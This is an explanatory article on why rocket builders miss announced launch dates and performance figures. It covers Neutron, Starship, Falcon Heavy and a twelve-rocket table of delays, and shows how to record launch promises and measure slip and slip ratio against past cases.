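# Launch promises and delivered rockets: why announced dates and performance are missed, and how to forecast from the record

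## Rockets, launch promises and the forecasting terms

Falcon 9, a rocket that the American company SpaceX builds and operates, flew 165 times in 2025. That was half of the world's launches to orbit that year, according to The Space Review's *Wishing for rockets*. Neutron, a smaller rocket from Rocket Lab, has yet to fly. Rocket Lab announced it in March 2021 with a first launch planned for 2024, and now expects that launch in 2027, according to Jspace News' *Rocket Lab posts $268 million quarter, expects Neutron in 2027* (2026).

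Both are launch vehicles, rockets that carry satellites, supplies or people into space. The companies and government agencies that build them usually announce years ahead when a new one will fly, how much it will lift and what a launch will cost. Neutron's delay is not unusual. Firefly Aerospace and Northrop Grumman said in 2022 that a medium-sized rocket, now called Eclipse, would enter service in 2025, after an interim version. In August 2026 Firefly's chief executive said Eclipse would first launch no earlier than 2027. But Falcon 9 was once a new rocket with a schedule too, and many late rockets do eventually fly. Anyone with money or a satellite at stake therefore has to judge how much to believe a builder's announced dates and figures.

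### What a launch vehicle does

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. In low Earth orbit, which begins a couple of hundred kilometres up and by convention ends at 2,000 km, this requires a speed of nearly 8 km per second. A suborbital flight can climb just as high, but it falls back to the ground before completing a lap, so launch tallies count the two separately. Starship, the giant rocket SpaceX intends as Falcon 9's successor, had made 13 test flights by August 2026, all of them suborbital. Wall (2025), in *SpaceX shatters its rocket launch record yet again*, excluded that year's five Starship tests from its count of 165 launches.

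Gaining speed takes a lot of propellant. The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains as *v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *v* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ its mass with full tanks and *m*₁ its mass with empty ones. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a kerosene engine's exhaust leaves at roughly 3.3 km per second. A single-stage rocket would therefore have to weigh about 17 times as much full as empty, which means it would be 94% propellant, leaving 6% for tanks, engines and cargo.

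Designers get round this by building rockets in stages, each with its own engines and tanks. The first stage, also called the booster, lifts the whole stack through the thick part of the atmosphere and drops away, and a much lighter second stage continues to orbit. The payload is the mass the rocket can carry to a stated orbit. It is a small fraction of the rocket's total mass, and every kilogram added to the second stage during development reduces it by a kilogram. The payload figure for an unbuilt rocket is therefore a forecast, as the launch date is.

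A payload figure needs a stated orbit because a rocket can carry less to more distant destinations. The Neutron design announced in 2021 was to lift 8,000 kg to low Earth orbit, but only 2,000 kg to the Moon and 1,500 kg to Mars or Venus. A rocket can also carry more if its first stage, or booster, is thrown away instead of recovered. A Falcon 9 booster normally keeps some propellant so that it can land and fly again, and one had made 32 flights by the end of 2025. Two launches that year carried communications satellites so heavy, and to such a high orbit, that the boosters had no fuel left to land.

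Flight rate is the number of launches a vehicle makes in a year. A higher flight rate lowers the cost per launch, because a factory, a launch pad and a staff cost much the same whether they support two launches a year or fifty.

People use "launch cost" to mean either what the operator spends on a flight or what the customer pays. The operator's cost is what it spends on building or refurbishing the vehicle, propellant, the crew at the pad and a share of the factory. The customer's price depends on what other rockets are on offer. Rocket Lab raised Neutron's base price to $70 million for several missions it sold in the third quarter of 2026, citing the industry's shortage of launch capacity. Neutron had not yet flown, so nobody could know what a flight would cost the company. Outsiders rarely see that figure even for a mature rocket. The documents SpaceX filed for its 2026 share sale give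 no simple internal cost per Falcon 9 launch, as the trade site New Space Economy pointed out.

Prices per kilogram need care because they usually assume a full rocket. If a Neutron launch costs $70 million and carries 13,000 kg, the payload Rocket Lab now gives, a customer who fills the rocket pays about $5,400 per kilogram, and one who half fills it pays twice that. Average prices can also differ from what buyers find in the market. In July 2026 researchers at Cambridge University put launch costs at $3,868 per kilogram and projected a fall to $273 by 2040. In a reply printed in The Space Review, an industry executive said "I wish", and explained that customers were struggling to find a launch at all and often paid a premium when they did.

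### What a launch promise can state, and who hears it

A launch promise can include a date, a payload, a price, a flight rate or a market (the satellites and customers the rocket will serve). Rocket Lab's press release announcing Neutron included all five.

| Promise | Announcement, March 2021 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | First launch in 2024 | First launch in 2027, no month given |
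| Payload | 8,000 kg to low Earth orbit | About 13,000 kg to low Earth orbit, with a reusable first stage |
| Price | Much lower costs, no figure | Base price of $70 million |
| Flight rate | High, no figure | No flights yet |
| Market | Able to lift 98% of the satellites forecast to launch through 2029 | 16 missions sold |

Only the date and the payload came with numbers that outsiders could later use to judge whether the company was right. The 98% is the share of satellites light enough for the rocket to lift, not a share of the launch market, and a rocket that could lift nearly every satellite might still sell very few launches.

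The five also depend on one another. If Neutron had flown in 2024, it would have had six calendar years of that satellite forecast to serve, but a first flight in 2027 leaves three at most. Starship's stated target is $10 to $100 per kilogram, against $2,700 to $3,000 on Falcon 9, and it assumes that a vehicle costing about $90 million to build will make 100 flights, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. Construction would then cost $900,000 a flight, but it would cost $9 million a flight if the vehicle flew only ten times. The price target is therefore only as credible as the number of flights, which there is room to doubt. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, told investors in August 2026 that Starship would probably be flying at least once a day within a year. At the time, it had not yet attempted an orbital flight, and few people in the industry expected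 it to fly that often.

Several audiences hear such statements and use them differently. Customers book launches on the strength of them, but also discount them. Rocket Lab sold eight Neutron launches for more than $515 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had filled the rocket's schedule into the 2030s (Boucher, 2026, *Rocket Lab Q3 2026*). New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, has been out of service since a launch pad explosion in May 2026, and Blue Origin aimed to have it flying again by the end of the year. The president of AST SpaceMobile, which needs New Glenn for its satellites, said in August that his company was "not betting on that in our numbers".

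Governments can allow for doubts about a new rocket in their procurement rules. The US Space Force selected Neutron in March 2025 for a programme of national security launches worth up to $5.6 billion over five years. Rocket Lab may bid for individual missions only after Neutron has flown successfully, according to News Wire's *Rocket Lab delays Neutron first launch to 2027 over tank dome voids* (2026).

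Rocket Lab's shares fell as much as 14% the day after it disclosed that Neutron's launch had moved to 2027, and closed 6.6% down. The 2021 announcement of Neutron, which gave a launch date, was partly addressed to investors. It carried a legal notice about Rocket Lab's planned merger with Vector Acquisition Corporation, a SPAC (a listed shell company that takes a private firm public by merging with it). The notice warned that results might differ materially from expectations and listed manufacturing challenges in developing Neutron among the possible causes. The flaw that pushed the launch into 2027 was a manufacturing fault, a set of voids in the dome of a propellant tank.

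Outsiders tend to forget that recruits are part of the audience. The release also mentioned a new factory and hundreds of new jobs, and an engineer deciding where to work for the next five years has reason to care whether the rocket will exist.

### The forecasting terms

*Slip* is the time between the first announced date of an event and the date it happened. A rocket promised for January 2022 and launched in January 2025 has a slip of three years. Slip is measured from the first date because companies announce new dates as old ones pass, and almost any project looks nearly on time when compared with its newest date.

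*Slip ratio* is the time a project took from its announcement, divided by the time promised at the announcement. If a company announced a rocket in January 2020, promised it in two years and took five, the slip ratio is 2.5.

The two measures can give different answers about which project did worse. Suppose company A promises a small rocket in one year and launches it after three, and company B promises a large one in six years and launches it after nine.

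| | Time promised | Time taken | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 3 |
| Company B | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years | 1.5 |

B's customers waited longer past the promised date, but A's announcement was a worse guide to how long the work would take. The choice between slip and slip ratio matters when someone uses an old case to correct a new promise. If a builder promises a third rocket in four years, adding A's slip gives a forecast of six years, while multiplying by A's slip ratio gives twelve. Very short promises inflate the ratio even when the delay is small. A launch due in one month that takes two has a slip ratio of 2, though it is only a month late.

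An *inside view* is a forecast built from the project's own plan, step by step. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, gave one in October 2026. The company had to build a new tank dome, check it with ultrasound for voids, and then assemble the first stage and put it through pressure and cold tests. Beck expected to finish all of this within the first quarter of 2027, after which the company could name a launch date. An *outside view* is a forecast built from how similar past projects turned out, such as how long other new rockets took.

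Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how far apart the inside and outside views can be. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. This is one anecdote, with figures from one person's memory, so it is weak evidence that the outside view is generally more accurate. But it shows that the same expert could hold both forecasts without noticing that they conflicted until somebody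 asked.

The past teams in that story are a *reference class*, the set of past projects used for the outside view. For Neutron, the reference class might be every medium-sized rocket that a private company has announced since 2000. Flyvbjerg advises making the class broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair. It is hard to do both with rockets because there are few of them. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. In Kahneman's story, the base rate of giving up was about 40%. If 12 of 40 announced rockets never flew, the base rate of never flying would be 30%.

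A *censored case* is a project still unfinished when the data are collected, so only its minimum slip is known. Neutron is an example. Even if "2024" meant December 31 of that year, a first flight in 2027 means a slip of at least two years, and the full slip is not yet known.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives each of 20 rockets a 70% chance of flying in its announced year is well calibrated if about 14 do. One missed launch is very weak evidence about calibration, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten.

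### Different ways to be wrong

A missed date, a missed performance figure and a rocket that never flies are different failures, and they hurt different people. A late rocket leaves a satellite in storage and its owner without revenue. A rocket that flies but falls short makes its customers buy more launches or wait longer for them. For example, United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin own, expected to fly its Vulcan rocket 16 to 18 times in 2026. By August it had flown once, and a booster fault had grounded it. A rocket that never flies can cost investors everything they put in. It also has no launch date from which to measure a slip, so a list of slips leaves out the worst outcomes, just as the range of seven to ten years in Kahneman's story left out the teams that gave up.

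Forecasts can also be too low. In the transport projects that Flyvbjerg reviewed, passenger numbers on new railways averaged 51.4% below forecast, but traffic on new roads averaged 9.5% above. A correction that assumed every forecast was too optimistic would have made the average road forecast worse. Neutron's payload may be a similar case in launch. The promised figure has risen from 8,000 kg to about 13,000 kg since the announcement, though the rocket has not yet flown. If it meets that figure, the rocket due in 2027 will lift over 60% more than the one Rocket Lab announced for 2024, and some of the delay may have gone into building a bigger vehicle.

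## Writing a promise down so that it can be checked

Measuring a slip requires a fixed promise, but many launch promises begin as a remark in a talk or a post online. A forecaster should therefore write each one down soon after hearing it, in a form that a stranger could later mark as kept or broken. The record should include the speaker, the date of the statement, the exact event promised, the threshold that separates success from a near miss, the deadline, the confidence the speaker expressed and any conditions.

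Elon Musk made a promise that shows how this works on September 28, 2019, at the Texas site where SpaceX was building Starship prototypes. He said the company would "want to try to reach orbit in less than six months", according to The Space Review's *Starships are meant to fly*. The record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, in a public talk |
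| Date | September 28, 2019 |
| Event | Starship reaches orbit (in Musk's words, "try to reach orbit") |
| Threshold | None given |
| Deadline | Less than six months away, so by March 28, 2020 |
| Confidence | "accurate to within a few months", though Musk said it would "sound totally nuts" |
| Condition | Design and manufacturing keep improving exponentially |

Filling in the table shows where the promise is unclear. "Try to reach orbit" could mean aiming for orbit or getting there, and Musk did not say how much of an orbit Starship had to complete. According to Spaceflight Now's *Elon Musk wants to move fast with SpaceX’s Starship*, he also said in the talk that an orbital attempt could come "next year", which allows any date up to the end of 2020. The recorder should enter both deadlines and state which one the slip is measured from. The six-month date is the better choice here because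 it is more specific.

No outsider could have checked Musk's condition about exponential improvement. A later condition was much easier to check. In March 2023 Musk forecast a first launch attempt near the end of the third week of April, assuming that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, took a few weeks to approve it. Space.com reported the forecast in *SpaceX now eyeing April for Starship's 1st orbital launch, Elon Musk says*. The FAA granted the licence, and Starship flew on April 20.

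A forecaster also has to decide whether an unmet condition cancels a promise. If the question is when a rocket will fly, it should not, because a missing licence delays a satellite just as a missing engine does. If the question is whether the speaker was honest, the condition matters a good deal. Keeping the promise in the record and noting whether its condition was met serves both purposes.

The record should include the speaker's confidence in their own words. In September 2026 Musk gave SpaceX a 50–60% chance of catching a returning Starship with the launch tower on the fifteenth test flight, and SpaceX caught it on November 14, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). A scorer can use probabilities like this to test calibration, but would first have to assign a number to a phrase like "highly confident", which Musk used in February 2022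 about reaching orbit that year.

### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The recorder should define the possible outcomes before the deadline arrives, while nobody has a reason to prefer one reading over another. Five are enough for most launch promises:

- Delivered: the event happened, as written, by the deadline.
- Late: the event happened after the deadline, so the slip is known.
- Overdue: the deadline has passed, the event has not happened and the speaker has not withdrawn the promise. This is a censored case.
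- Dropped: the speaker has withdrawn the promise or adopted a plan that rules it out.
- Redefined: the speaker has kept the name of the goal but changed the event, the threshold or the vehicle.

New Space Economy (2026) sorted SpaceX's milestones since 2002 into nearly the same categories. When SpaceX redefined a goal, the site opened a new entry and left the old one with its original target. It listed dropped goals but kept them out of its averages.

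Abandoned goals are hard to check because a company may stop mentioning them. One workable rule is to treat a goal as dropped once its date is two years past and the company has not repeated it, though the exact period matters less than choosing it beforehand.

Test flights need their own definition of success. The day before the first attempt to launch the full Starship rocket in April 2023, Musk said the flight would probably not succeed "if by success one means reaching orbit". The Space Review's *Grading on a suborbital curve* reports that he mainly hoped the rocket would clear the launch pad, and that he would count the flight a success if it produced any information that improved later designs. Almost any launch would meet that standard, so it can't be used to score a promise to reach orbit, though it may be a sensible way to run a test programme.

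### When did Starship reach orbit?

The April 2023 flight was the first with Starship on top of its booster, Super Heavy. SpaceX had called it an orbital flight test for some time, and the label spread to other calendars, such as SpacePolicyOnline's *FIRST ORBITAL TEST FLIGHT OF SPACEX'S STARSHIP* (2023). But SpaceX planned for Starship to splash down off Hawaii 90 minutes after liftoff, before completing a lap of Earth and without the engine burns needed to enter and leave orbit. An FAA official called the path "nearly orbital", and in the last weeks before launch SpaceX switched to the name "integrated flight test". The rocket began to tumble during the flight, and SpaceX destroyed it after about four minutes, before the stages had separated.

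Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, seven years to the day after Musk's talk. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that SpaceX had intended all 13 earlier flights to be suborbital. On Flight 14, one of the ship's six engines shut down early, and SpaceX's webcast briefly announced that the ship would not reach orbit. Controllers then decided that the engines they still needed were healthy. A 19-second burn put Starship into a roughly circular orbit about 275 km up, where it released 26 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that SpaceX had planned about six orbits but brought the ship down after nearly two.

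The size of the slip therefore depends on which event the recorder wrote down, and on which promise:

| Promise | Event counted | Promised for | Happened | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's talk, September 2019 | First launch of the full rocket | March 2020 | April 2023 | 37 months | 7 |
| Musk's talk, September 2019 | First orbit | March 2020 | September 2026 | 78 months | 14 |
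| New Space Economy's entry, "circa 2020" | First launch of the full rocket | Summer 2021 | April 2023 | 20 months | 2.1 |
| New Space Economy's entry, "circa 2020" | First orbit | Summer 2021 | September 2026 | About 61 months | About 4.4 |

The ratios of 7 and 14 are high in large part because the promised wait was very short, but the gap in months is large even without them. The third row comes from New Space Economy, which gave April 20, 2023 as the date of Starship's "first orbital flight" and marked the goal as achieved. The fourth row keeps the site's starting point and changes only the event, which triples the slip. The site's own rule was to match each milestone to the first event that fitted its original definition. Starship had not yet reached orbit when the site compiled its table in June 2026, so by that rule it should have listed the goal as overdue. Starting from a 2021 target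 also leaves out the earlier promise from 2019.

Forecasting sites often run into this problem because they have to declare an answer. *When will a SpaceX Starship reach orbit?* (ThirdEyeOpen, 2021) drew predictions from 149 forecasters on Metaculus, a site where users state probabilities for future events. Their median date was May 7, 2022. Metaculus recorded the result as later than January 1, 2025, so it did not count the April 2023 flight as reaching orbit.

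Changing the threshold can change the answer. Another user, lbiii (2024), posted *How many Starship launches will reach low-Earth orbit in 2024?* on April 1, and Metaculus annulled it the same day. A week later lbiii asked instead how many launches would reach an altitude of 160 km that year. The answer was four, but Metaculus' *Will SpaceX's Starship reach orbit in 2024?* (2024) resolved as No.

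Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, argued about the word "reach" in a question about Starship and orbit. One objected that people generally agree Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, reached orbit in 1961 although he did not finish a full lap. The question's creator changed "reach" to "complete", and the title became Manifold's *When will Starship complete an orbit?*. A later question, Manifold's *When will Starship reach orbit?*, defined the term more fully. Starship had to make at least one uninterrupted lap, on a path whose lowest point stayed above roughly 100 km, so that it could have kept circling without further thrust. Flight 14 meets this definition, but Gagarin's flight would not.

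Definitions that rely on press reports are weaker. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2023) asked whether Starship would reach orbit before April 1, 2023, and said it would decide from media reports. Starship had not flown by then, so the answer was easy. If the deadline had been a month later and the flight had gone to plan, the organisers would have had to decide from articles about an "orbital" test that never entered orbit.

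### Replaced and redefined goals: the Mars dates

SpaceX's Mars targets are harder to log, because the vehicle, the date and the company's priorities have all changed. *Musk on Mars*, by the blogger mceglowski, is a chronology of Musk's statements and a good raw record. The table lists some of the main entries since 2016 and what has become of each.

| Said in | Promise | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
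|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Red Dragon, an uncrewed capsule, launches to Mars | As soon as May 2018 | Moved to 2020, then dropped in July 2017 |
| September 2017 | Uncrewed cargo ships (the later Starship) leave for Mars | 2022 | Overdue; later dates replaced it |
| September 2017 | First astronauts leave for Mars | 2024 | Overdue; later dates replaced it |
| December 2020 | SpaceX sends people to Mars | 2026, or 2024 with luck | Replaced by later dates |
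| September 2024 | First uncrewed Starships leave for Mars | In two years | SpaceX turned to the Moon first in February 2026 |
| March 2025 | People land on Mars | 2029 at the earliest, 2031 more likely | Not yet due |

One announcement may need two entries in the record, as with SpaceX's Red Dragon. SpaceX dropped the capsule in 2017, which closes any entry for that vehicle. But the company kept its goal of sending a spacecraft to Mars, and that goal has been overdue since 2018. It makes sense to keep both entries, link them, and measure the goal's delay from the original date.

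Musk's shift in February 2026 needs similar care, because he postponed the Mars goal but did not drop it. He wrote that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first, since that might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. He also said work on a Mars city would begin in about five to seven years.

When a promise gives a range, the record should include both ends. In 2011 Musk said people would be on Mars in ten years at best and 15 to 20 at worst, so a landing in 2031 would still fall within that forecast. It would, however, come years after the 2024 departure he announced in 2017. The record should also include any hedges. Spaceflight Now reported that by 2019 SpaceX was describing its 2022 target for an uncrewed flight as an "aspirational goal".

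Careful recorders can disagree when they work from years alone. New Space Economy lists a 2020 announcement of an uncrewed Starship flight to Mars in 2024, while mceglowski quotes Musk in December 2020 giving a timeline of two years, which means 2022. They may be referring to different remarks. A log with the date and wording of each remark would show whether they are.

### Wording that misleads

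A speaker who says "could", "aims" or "plans" commits to very little. In February 2022 Musk said Starship's first orbital flight could come in another month or two, and also that he was confident it would reach orbit by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX’s Starship rocket could make its first orbital flight* (2022). The first statement asserted only a possibility, so no later event could strictly have proved it false. Starship missed the second date by nearly four years. The recorder should log "could" dates separately and not score them as deadlines.

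"No earlier than" is a standard phrase in launch announcements, and it gives only a lower limit. Firefly's chief executive said Eclipse would launch no earlier than 2027, and a first flight in 2031 would be consistent with that. People often repeat such dates as though the company expected to launch then. The record should give an earliest date and leave the deadline blank, and a customer who needs a deadline should ask for one. "As early as" also gives only a lower limit. SpaceX's filing for its 2026 share sale said it planned to begin deploying computing satellites "as early as 2028", and New Space Economy advised reading that as the optimistic end of the range, not the central estimate.

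Flight 14 shows how much shorter a delay looks when it is measured from the newest date instead of the first. In early August 2026 Musk tentatively scheduled the flight for the end of that month. It moved to mid-September and then to September 28, so Starship reached orbit about four weeks late by the August schedule and six and a half years late by the 2019 one. Likewise, the April 2023 launch was on time by the previous month's forecast. A newer date is usually a better forecast of when the rocket will fly, so a forecaster should use it for that. But it is little help in judging how far to trust a first announcement, which is often all a customer or investor has when deciding.

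### What a count of hundreds of promises can tell a forecaster

All of these choices affect the result when someone scores many promises at once. In June 2026 the New York Times published such a count for Musk. Grind, Ewing and colleagues (*NYT Analysis*) went through more than 69,000 of his social media posts and public comments from the previous 15 years and found 602 business goals with a deadline, according to NDTV. The goals covered SpaceX, his electric car company Tesla and his other businesses. Musk had met about 19% of them on time, and another 35% came late or never. The journalists could not check 33% because there was no public update or the goal was too vague, and 13% were not yet due.

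The Daily Beast summed this up as fewer than one in five promises delivered. That is accurate, but it is the wrong number for a forecast, because it treats goals whose deadlines have not arrived as if Musk had missed them. Other denominators give very different figures:

| Goals included | Calculation | Share met on time |
|---|---|---|
| All 602 | 19 / 100 | 19% |
| All that were due | 19 / 87 | 22% |
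| Only those the journalists could judge | 19 / 54 | 35% |
| All that were due, if Musk met every uncheckable one | 52 / 87 | 60% |

For a promise specific enough to check, 35% is the best of the four starting points. Using it assumes that Musk met the uncheckable goals as often as the others, which is probably generous. Companies publicise their successes, so a goal with no public update was more likely missed than met. The true figure for goals already due may therefore lie between 22% and 35%. No percentage helps with a promise too vague to check, so the forecaster should first ask for a clearer one.

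The 35% share also depends on how the journalists counted repeated promises. More than 60 of the goals concern self-driving cars and robotaxis, according to the Daily Beast, and Musk has repeated versions of that promise since 2016. If the journalists scored 60 of them as missed, leaving those out would raise the share met from 35% to about 43%. Counting every statement is reasonable for judging how far to trust his next dated promise, but a repeated promise should count only once when estimating how often his projects deliver what was promised.

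The result for SpaceX alone looks better, partly because the journalists allowed more time. Of roughly 150 SpaceX goals, about 32% were complete within a year of the target date, and about 19% were more than a year late or never happened. Among the goals with a known result, 63% were therefore achieved within a year of the target date. The 63% is not comparable with the 35%, because it covers a different set of goals and uses a looser threshold. An extra year also matters much less for a Mars landing than for a product due next month.

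In the count, Musk met nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 but fewer than half of those from 2020. His record appears to have worsened, but the percentage can also fall because someone announces more goals. A person who meets 12 goals every year scores 75% after announcing 16 and 40% after announcing 30, without becoming any slower. FlowingData, a site about statistics and charts, noticed in the same count that Musk made more promises over the years, while the number he met each year changed little in the past five. That observation covers roughly the years after 2020, so it applies more to the later record than to the fall from 2015 to 2020.

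The kind of goal also changed. Musk first promised full self-driving in 2016, so those goals appear only in the years after the good one. Recent goals are counted only if their deadlines were short, because the others are not yet due, and short deadlines may be easier to miss. Breaking down each year's goals by subject and length of deadline would show how much of the decline remains after accounting for these changes.

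The fall in the share of promises met still matters to a forecaster, whatever its cause. If Musk now makes more promises for each one he keeps, his next promise deserves less weight than one he made in 2015, even if his companies work as fast as they did then.

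## Measuring how late new rockets arrive

A satellite owner whose launch depends on a rocket from Europe or Japan needs a reference class of rockets, with an announcement, a first promised date and a first flight for each. Musk's record is little help to that owner. Companies and governments announced the twelve rockets below between 1987 and 2019.

Where possible, the first target comes from the builder's own announcement or from reporting within days of it. SpaceX (2003) gave a date for Falcon 1, its first rocket, on its website. *SpaceX unveils large booster* (2005) reported the date for Falcon 9, and SpaceNews' *Falcon Heavy will lift more than twice as much* carried SpaceX's release on Falcon Heavy. Via Satellite's *Rocket Lab Electron* (2014) covered Electron, Rocket Lab's small rocket. *The anatomy of a delay* (Davis, 2017) traced the dates of the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's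 rocket for sending astronauts beyond low Earth orbit. The remaining targets and most first-flight dates come from later reviews: Astralytical's *High Ambitions/Low Bar*, New Space Economy's *Neutron’s Updated Schedule in Context, With Plan Versus Actual Milestones* and the same site's analysis of SpaceX's record.

Slips and ratios are calculated in whole calendar months. A target that names only a year counts as December of that year, which favours the builder. An announcement known only by its year counts as July of that year. New Space Economy places H3's announcement in the mid-2010s, so it counts as July 2015. A first flight counts whether or not the rocket reached orbit.

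| Rocket and builder | Announced | First target | First flight | Slip (months) | Slip ratio | Source of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, European Space Agency | 1987 | 1995 | June 1996 | 6 | 1.1 | Astralytical |
| Falcon 1, SpaceX | March 2003 | Late 2003 | March 2006 | 27 | 4.0 | SpaceX |
| Falcon 9, SpaceX | September 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | 30 | 2.1 | *SpaceX unveils large booster* |
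| Falcon Heavy, SpaceX | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 50 | 2.6 | SpaceNews |
| SLS, NASA | September 2011 | End of 2017 | November 2022 | 59 | 1.8 | Davis |
| LauncherOne, Virgin Orbit | 2012 | 2016 | May 2020 | 41 | 1.8 | Astralytical |
| Electron, Rocket Lab | July 2014 | 2015 | May 2017 | 17 | 2.0 | Via Satellite |
| Vulcan, United Launch Alliance | 2014 | 2019 | January 2024 | 49 | 1.8 | New Space Economy |
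| Ariane 6, ArianeGroup | 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | 43 | 1.6 | New Space Economy |
| H3, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Mid-2010s | 2020 | March 2023 | 27 | 1.4 | New Space Economy |
| New Glenn, Blue Origin | 2016 | 2020 | January 2025 | 49 | 1.9 | Astralytical |
| Starship with its booster, SpaceX | September 2019 | March 2020 | April 2023 | 37 | 7.2 | Astralytical |

All twelve rockets flew late, by 6 to 59 months, with a median of 39. The median slip ratio is 1.9, so a typical rocket in this group took nearly twice as long as its builder first said. The ratios range from 1.1 to 7.2.

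The rule for year-only targets has a moderate effect on the results. If "2013" means the middle of 2013, the median slip rises to about 42 months and the median ratio to 2.0. The choice of rockets can matter as much. Astralytical also lists Atlas V and Delta IV, two American rockets scheduled for 2000 under US military contracts, which first flew in August and November 2002. It gives no announcement date for them, so their slip ratios can't be calculated, but including their slips of 20 and 23 months would lower the median slip to about 34 months.

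Articles written years later are a poor source for a rocket's first target date because they often omit it. The Space Review's *New year, new (and overdue) rockets* (2022) lists Vulcan among four rockets due in 2020, but New Space Economy gives an earlier target of 2019. Measuring from 2020 would understate Vulcan's delay by a year.

SpaceX's four rockets have the four highest ratios in the table, with a median of 3.3 against 1.8 for the other eight, but their median slip is shorter, at about 34 months against 42. Their ratios are high because SpaceX promised such short waits. Its median promise was 18 months and its median first flight came after 50, while the other builders' medians were 65 months and nearly nine years. A customer would have been right to trust SpaceX's dates less than a rival's, but would usually have waited less time for its rocket to fly. Starship makes SpaceX look faster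 in this comparison than it was, because the company had been working on it under other names for years before Musk's 2019 talk.

### Falcon Heavy: seven years from announcement to flight

Falcon Heavy is the best-documented late rocket in the table. SpaceX (2005) offered a heavy version in the release that announced Falcon 9, but gave no separate date for it. On April 5, 2011, ten months after Falcon 9's first flight, Musk announced a date at the National Press Club in Washington. The design looked simple. SpaceX would attach a Falcon 9 first stage to each side of another and light all 27 engines together.

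According to the release, Falcon Heavy would arrive at SpaceX's launch site in California by the end of 2012, with liftoff "soon thereafter", and would first launch from Florida in late 2013 or 2014. Later accounts gave the date simply as 2013. The measured slip depends on which date is used. Reading "soon thereafter" as March 2013 gives a slip of 59 months and a ratio of 3.6. But the rocket's first flight was from Florida, and counting from the latest Florida date, December 2014, gives a slip of only 38 months.

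SpaceX then gave a series of new dates:

| SpaceX's statement | First launch expected |
|---|---|
| April 2011 | Soon after the end of 2012 |
| February 2014 | Early 2015 |
| 2015 | Spring 2016 |
| 2016 | May, then September, then no earlier than November |
| July 2017 | Before the end of December |
| Late 2017 | Early 2018 |
| January 27, 2018 | February 6, 2018 |

The 2014 entry comes from National Space Society's *First Falcon Heavy Launch Delayed Until Next Year* (2014), and the 2016 dates come from The Christian Science Monitor's *SpaceX delays Falcon Heavy rocket debut launch* (2016). Fortune (2018) reported the last date, followed by the word "Hopefully", and that date was correct. In 2014, Musk expected a launch in about a year, but it took four. That forecast was not much better than the original, even though SpaceX had done three more years of design work.

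Musk explained the delay at a space station conference in July 2017, as quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Musk sets expectations low for maiden Falcon Heavy launch*. He said that adding two boosters sounded easy, "but then everything changes". The side boosters push so hard on the central core that SpaceX had to redesign the core's whole airframe. The airflow changed, and vibration and noise tripled, exceeding the levels SpaceX had tested much of the hardware for. The rocket also needed a way to drop its side boosters in flight, and SpaceX had no test stand strong enough to fire all 27 engines together. "We were pretty naive about that," he said, according to Via Satellite's *The 15-Year Backstory of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy* (2019).

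After the flight he said that SpaceX had tried to cancel the programme three times, and guessed that it had cost over half a billion dollars. The Space Review's *Falcon Heavy finally takes flight* also reports that the fins that steer the side boosters home had to be redesigned because the boosters' nose caps changed the airflow.

This engineering explanation is probably sound, but it leaves out the company's priorities. In 2014 Musk said the difficulty was finding three spare cores without disrupting launches for paying customers. Via Satellite attributes the delay to problems with Falcon 9, and in September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on one of SpaceX's Florida pads, which moved all its Florida launches to the pad planned for Falcon Heavy. Falcon 9 had meanwhile grown powerful enough to lift most of the satellites that would once have needed the bigger rocket, so SpaceX had less reason to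 hurry. Outsiders can't divide the 50 months among these causes. But for a forecaster in 2011, whether SpaceX would have three Falcon 9 cores to spare was at least as important a question as whether they could fly together.

### The same rocket on different clocks

A slip ratio depends on the start date chosen, and a builder's work has several plausible ones, as Falcon 1 shows. SpaceX began operations in June 2002. By spring 2003 the company expected, according to its website, to have the rocket ready for launch late that year. *The Falcon and the showman*, in The Space Review, describes the unveiling of Falcon 1 in Washington on December 4, 2003. Musk then expected a launch in late March 2004. New Space Economy measures from January 2004, with a target of the middle of that year. The rocket flew on March 24, 2006.

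| Clock starts | Target | Time promised (months) | Time taken (months) | Slip (months) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX begins operations, June 2002 | Late 2003 | 18 | 45 | 27 | 2.5 |
| Date on SpaceX's website, March 2003 | Late 2003 | 9 | 36 | 27 | 4.0 |
| Unveiling, December 4, 2003 | Late March 2004 | 4 | 28 | 24 | 7.0 |
| New Space Economy's entry, January 2004 | Mid-2004 | 6 | 27 | 21 | 4.5 |

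The slip stays between 21 and 27 months while the ratio nearly triples, because each row divides roughly the same two-year delay by a different promised time to launch. Only the target in the table from SpaceX's website fits the definition of slip used here, because it was the first date the company is known to have announced. SpaceNews later reported another original date, January 2004.

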